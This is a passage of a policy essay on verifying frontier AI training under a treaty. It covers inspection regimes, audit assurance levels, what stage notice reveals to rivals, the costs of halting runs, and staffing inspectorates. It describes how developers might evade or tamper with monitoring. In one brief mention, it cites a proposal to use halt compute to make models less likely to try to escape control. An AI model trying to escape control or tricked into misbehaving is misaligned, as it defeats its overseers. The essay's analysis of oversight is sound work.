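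If such a rule counted all the compute behind a model, it could exempt data that demonstrably existed before a fixed date, so that the count would not go back indefinitely.

### Monitoring first, visits second

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examines how past treaties organised inspections, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty had two parties, they inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

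Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that a treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things like power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit when the monitoring showed an anomaly or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the most important sites. The figures show what states have been willing to sign, but not which arrangements caught violators.

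They would also let an anomaly trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states tend not to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. This would avoid the veto in the draft treaty, but the trigger would have to be very reliable. In simulations, the best method for monitoring a whole facility's power raised about one false alarm every thousand days. With 1,000 facilities, that would be about one a day, enough to use up a limit of 20 inspections in under three weeks.

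The table compares the regimes on the points that matter most for a training run.

| Regime | Notice of a run | Inspectors on site | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration (War on the Rocks) | Required above a threshold | When records look wrong | Bans undeclared runs above the threshold, but lets declared ones proceed |
| Whole-lab inspection (AI Frontiers) | Inspectors see it in the company's systems | Permanently | Inspectors can bar a model's deployment |
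| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Required, with access to code and data | At the start of a run, and continuously at large clusters | Inspectors can refuse approval, and the technical body can order a pause |
| Oversight during the run | Needed so that inspectors can be there | Throughout the run | Inspectors can pause the run, subject to appeal |
| Monitoring first (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Not a central feature | After an anomaly, on request, or routinely at the most important sites | Not specified |

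### Four levels of assurance

Inspection regimes can provide very different degrees of certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What could still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, and some internal information | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
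| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems, samples of training logs, records of compute use, and staff | Undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs, and anyone relevant | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

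At the third level, auditors would review decisions about major training runs as the company made them, which would give the auditors something close to stage notice. The fourth level adds regular unannounced inspections and several independent teams, so the company would get little or no visit notice. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China may need the fourth level. When the stakes were very high, a party that expected the company to deceive its auditors whenever it could wouldn't rely on a lower level.

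Nobody can provide that level yet. When the paper came out in January 2026, companies could already arrange audits at the first level, and Brundage and colleagues expected the second to be possible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and they called both dates uncertain.

The estimates of several million dollars for the upper levels may well be too low. Anthropic and Accenture's planned spending on embedded evaluation comes to at least $400 million a year, though that budget may cover much more than one company's audits.

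Cheaper audits can also mislead people who read too much into them. An auditor at the second level might describe the example run perfectly but not know about a riskier model the same company was training elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses all its chips.

### What a schedule tells a rival

Giving inspectors more access also lets an adversary learn more from them. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The access a state needs to be sure that its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state can't check compliance from outside and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, and both are true of AI training.

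A rival can learn a lot from even a bare schedule of stages. Suppose the developer in the example declares that it will do 5×10^26 operations in 145 days. Dividing the operations by the time gives 4×10^19 operations a second, which suggests about 100,000 chips of a familiar type. If the developer later moves the date for passing 10^26 operations from day 29 to day 36, the rival can infer that the developer is losing about a fifth of its time to breakdowns. If the date moves to day 66, the rival knows that the cluster has serious problems. The start date for RL would also help the rival guess when the model will be released.

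A rule could require less precise notice, such as a statement that the run would pass 10^26 operations at some point in a given two-month period. The rival would learn less about the cluster, but inspectors would struggle to plan a visit. The developer could instead give the exact schedule only to a neutral secretariat that kept it confidential, if both sides trusted the secretariat's computers and staff.

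Daley describes the engineering task as to "separate the compliance signal from the secret". The host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they don't need. Daley calls this property filterability.

The draft treaty does badly by this standard. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors pass on only relevant information after a challenge inspection, and would forbid them to take data out of a training site. But the technical body would give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or generated. This would help each government reach its own judgment, but it would also pass any secret the body learned to the rival government. Whole-lab inspection would do even less to protect secrets, since inspectors would read the company's messages.

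A long series of simple, harmless-looking compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use (War on the Rocks). Improvements in AI will help both inspectors and spies, and a rival can store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A host therefore can't know how much it is revealing when it agrees to the reports.

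Even zero-knowledge proofs would reveal some information, if developers could produce them for a frontier run. A rival that received one every month would learn that the run was continuing.

### Why a leader might refuse to give warning

Advance notice helps the side that is behind more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In the example, notice on day 0 would reach a rival 205 days before the model's release, which is longer than that lead. The rival could use the time to start its own run, recruit staff, or try to steal or sabotage the model.

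The rival wouldn't learn how to build the model from the notice, however, and it would need time to buy and install chips. How much the leader loses by giving notice depends on what it expects to gain from being first. If a six-month lead brings six months of better products, the leader loses little, and it gets the same notice of its rival's runs. But the leader might lose the race by giving notice if the first state to build a sufficiently capable model can keep its advantage for good. Daley concludes that the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

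Nobody knows which of these is true, and a government that is ahead will hear from many people who expect the lasting monopoly. Its domestic opponents can also use any doubt the monitoring leaves to demand more access to the rival, which then demands the same in return. Both sides end up exposing more than they intended, or they abandon the agreement.

Notice could come later in the run, but it would be less useful. If the developer had to report only when it passed 10^26 operations, the rival would hear on day 29 and still have 176 days before the release. Alternatively, the developer could hand over a commitment to its schedule on day 0 and open it after the release. This would prove that it had not invented the schedule afterwards, but the rival would have no warning.

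### Do rivals already know the secrets?

Supporters of intrusive inspection reply that there isn't much left to protect. AI Frontiers points out that employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards, and that states can bribe staff or break into computers. A country that raced ahead in secret would soon lose its methods to its rival. Fist, Khan and colleagues make a milder claim when they argue for more public disclosure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think most or all frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical trends, such as how performance improves with compute.

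The milder claim is more convincing. Companies that train similar models on similar chips are likely to find the same regularities, so an inspector who learned them would take home little new information. But Fist and colleagues make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and an inspector in the room would be most likely to see those.

AI Frontiers goes too far in suggesting that whole-lab inspection would change little. An inspector with lawful access to the logs gets a complete and current record and can ask an engineer to explain it, while a spy gets fragments, often late, and can't be sure they are genuine. The inspector may also learn where the weights are and who guards them, which would help with theft or sabotage. AI Frontiers gives no measure of how much rivals now steal, so it can't show that the difference is small.

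The argument is also weaker than it seems, because if China already knew nearly everything about American runs, it would have little need for American stage notice. Inspection would still give both sides signed evidence that can settle a dispute in public, whereas using a spy's report that way would expose the spy. A state would then be giving up secrets to get evidence it can show to others. The start date of a run may be worth disclosing for that purpose, but the training code is not.

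### Three inspections or seven

Technical measurements can't determine how much doubt governments should accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks.

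An invented example shows why science couldn't settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose that in one year, seismometers recorded ten tremors that might have been explosions, and one was a secret test. Three inspections, chosen at random, would have a 30% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 70% chance. Under Avenhaus's condition, if a secret test was worth a quarter of what the state would lose if caught, inspectors would need a chance above 20% to deter it, so three inspections would be enough. If the test was worth as much as the state would lose, they would need a chance above 50%, and three would be too few.

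Better seismometers might have cut the number of suspicious tremors from ten to five, but neither government could have used them to work out how much a secret test was worth to the other, or how many foreign inspectors it should accept near its own military sites.

The draft treaty's figure of 20 challenge inspections a year is the same kind of number, and Scher and colleagues present their figures as best guesses. Negotiators could easily spend months arguing over whether it should be 20 or 8. The number would probably depend as much on how each side felt about the other's spies as on the quality of the monitoring.

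AI negotiators may be tempted to cover large pre-training runs and leave out the smaller RL runs that are harder to check, just as the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. Such a treaty would be easier to sign but would miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

### What a halt would cost

A hold point costs the developer whatever its chips would otherwise have done. A rough estimate is

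cost = idle chips × hours × rental price of a chip per hour

If all 100,000 chips in the example stood idle for a day at $2 an hour each, the cost would be $4.8 million, but that hourly rate is out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October and gives a median advertised price of $3.53. An idle day would cost about $6.6 million at the rental price, or $8.5 million at the advertised price.

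Prices have also been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing the investment firm a16z, that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. That implies a price of about $2 at the start of the year, if the two sources measure the same thing. Rents for the newer H200 and B200 had more than doubled. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the GB200, another recent model, from $6.22 an hour in early September. At that price, an idle day would cost about $15 million. That was the cheapest offer on a comparison site, so it is weak evidence of what a large customer pays. Newer chips also do more work in an hour, so a developer would need fewer of them for the same run.

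The next table uses the $2.74 price. The 45-day halt is the length of a provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

| Length of halt | All chips idle | 70% of chips doing other useful work |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $6.6 million | $2.0 million |
| One week | $46 million | $14 million |
| 45 days | $296 million | $89 million |

Renting the chips for all of pre-training would cost about $950 million. A day's halt would add about 0.7% to that, and a week's halt about 5%. A few short halts would annoy a company, but a 45-day halt could change its plans.

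The delay may cost more than leaving the chips idle. If the developer expected the new model to bring in an extra $10 billion a year, each day's delay would postpone about $27 million in revenue, four times the cost of the idle chips. Some of that money would arrive later, but some would go to a competitor that had not stopped. Halting all developers at the same stage would prevent that loss to competitors, which is a good argument for setting hold points by law or treaty.

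The developer can reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions with existing models or running tests on the checkpoint that the inspectors are examining. AI Frontiers suggests that during a slowdown, companies could use large amounts of compute to make models harder to trick into misbehaving and less likely to try to escape control. Fist and colleagues likewise propose that companies move resources to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI more quickly.

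Inspectors could use part of a halt to re-execute 59 randomly chosen hours of the run on the whole cluster, which would cost $16 million at $2.74 per chip per hour. Doing this during a halt would save the developer from having to interrupt the run again.

Switching the chips to other work goes much better when the developer knows the date of the halt in advance. With two weeks' notice, it can line up customers or experiments, but after a sudden alert, most of the chips may sit idle for the first day or two. Inspectors also have to check that the other work isn't the halted run under a new name. Ordinary use of existing models is probably the easiest replacement to check, because power meters can help distinguish it from training.

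### Finding and keeping inspectors

Finding skilled people for a halt may be harder than finding the money. Inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but AI companies would want to hire most of the people who could inspect them well.

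Few people have the expertise to do these inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Recruiting an inspectorate of 200 experts from these companies would take 4% of their technical staff.

But not every inspector needs that background. A technician can learn to count chips, check seals and read power meters, and most of the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate would do this kind of work. An inspector who reviews a safety case for an RL run, or decides whether an engineer's explanation of a restart makes sense, needs to have done similar work. A regime might employ a few hundred technicians on ordinary salaries and a few dozen experts on much higher ones.

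Paying the experts properly would be cheap compared with halting runs. Fifty experts at $500,000 a year would cost $25 million, about as much as leaving the example cluster idle for four days. If better inspectors could reach a decision four days sooner on one such run a year, the savings would cover their salaries. Governments may still find it difficult to pay an inspector several times as much as a minister.

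Inspectorates can also easily lose experience. The OPCW limits staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. AI technology also changes every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would need regular retraining and the inspection rules would need continual revision.

Many departing inspectors would go to work for AI companies. The companies fear this because an inspector earning $130,000 who has read one company's training code could be worth millions to another. The risk exists even before inspectors leave. Brundage and colleagues note that information could spread when several companies share the same auditors.

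They suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors could also examine different parts of a company. This would limit what any one auditor learns, but make it harder for anyone to see the company as a whole, which is the aim of the audits they propose. A lead auditor would have to combine the findings and would need the strictest terms.

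A paid cooling-off period would remove much of the remaining risk. Paying a departing expert $500,000 not to work for AI companies for a year would cost less than two idle hours of the example cluster. Methods in this field become outdated quickly, so a year's delay would remove much of their value to a competitor.

None of this helps between rival states, because the inspector already works for the rival. A Chinese inspector in California or an American inspector in Hangzhou would go home to a government that wanted to know everything they had learned, so the host can only limit what the inspector sees.
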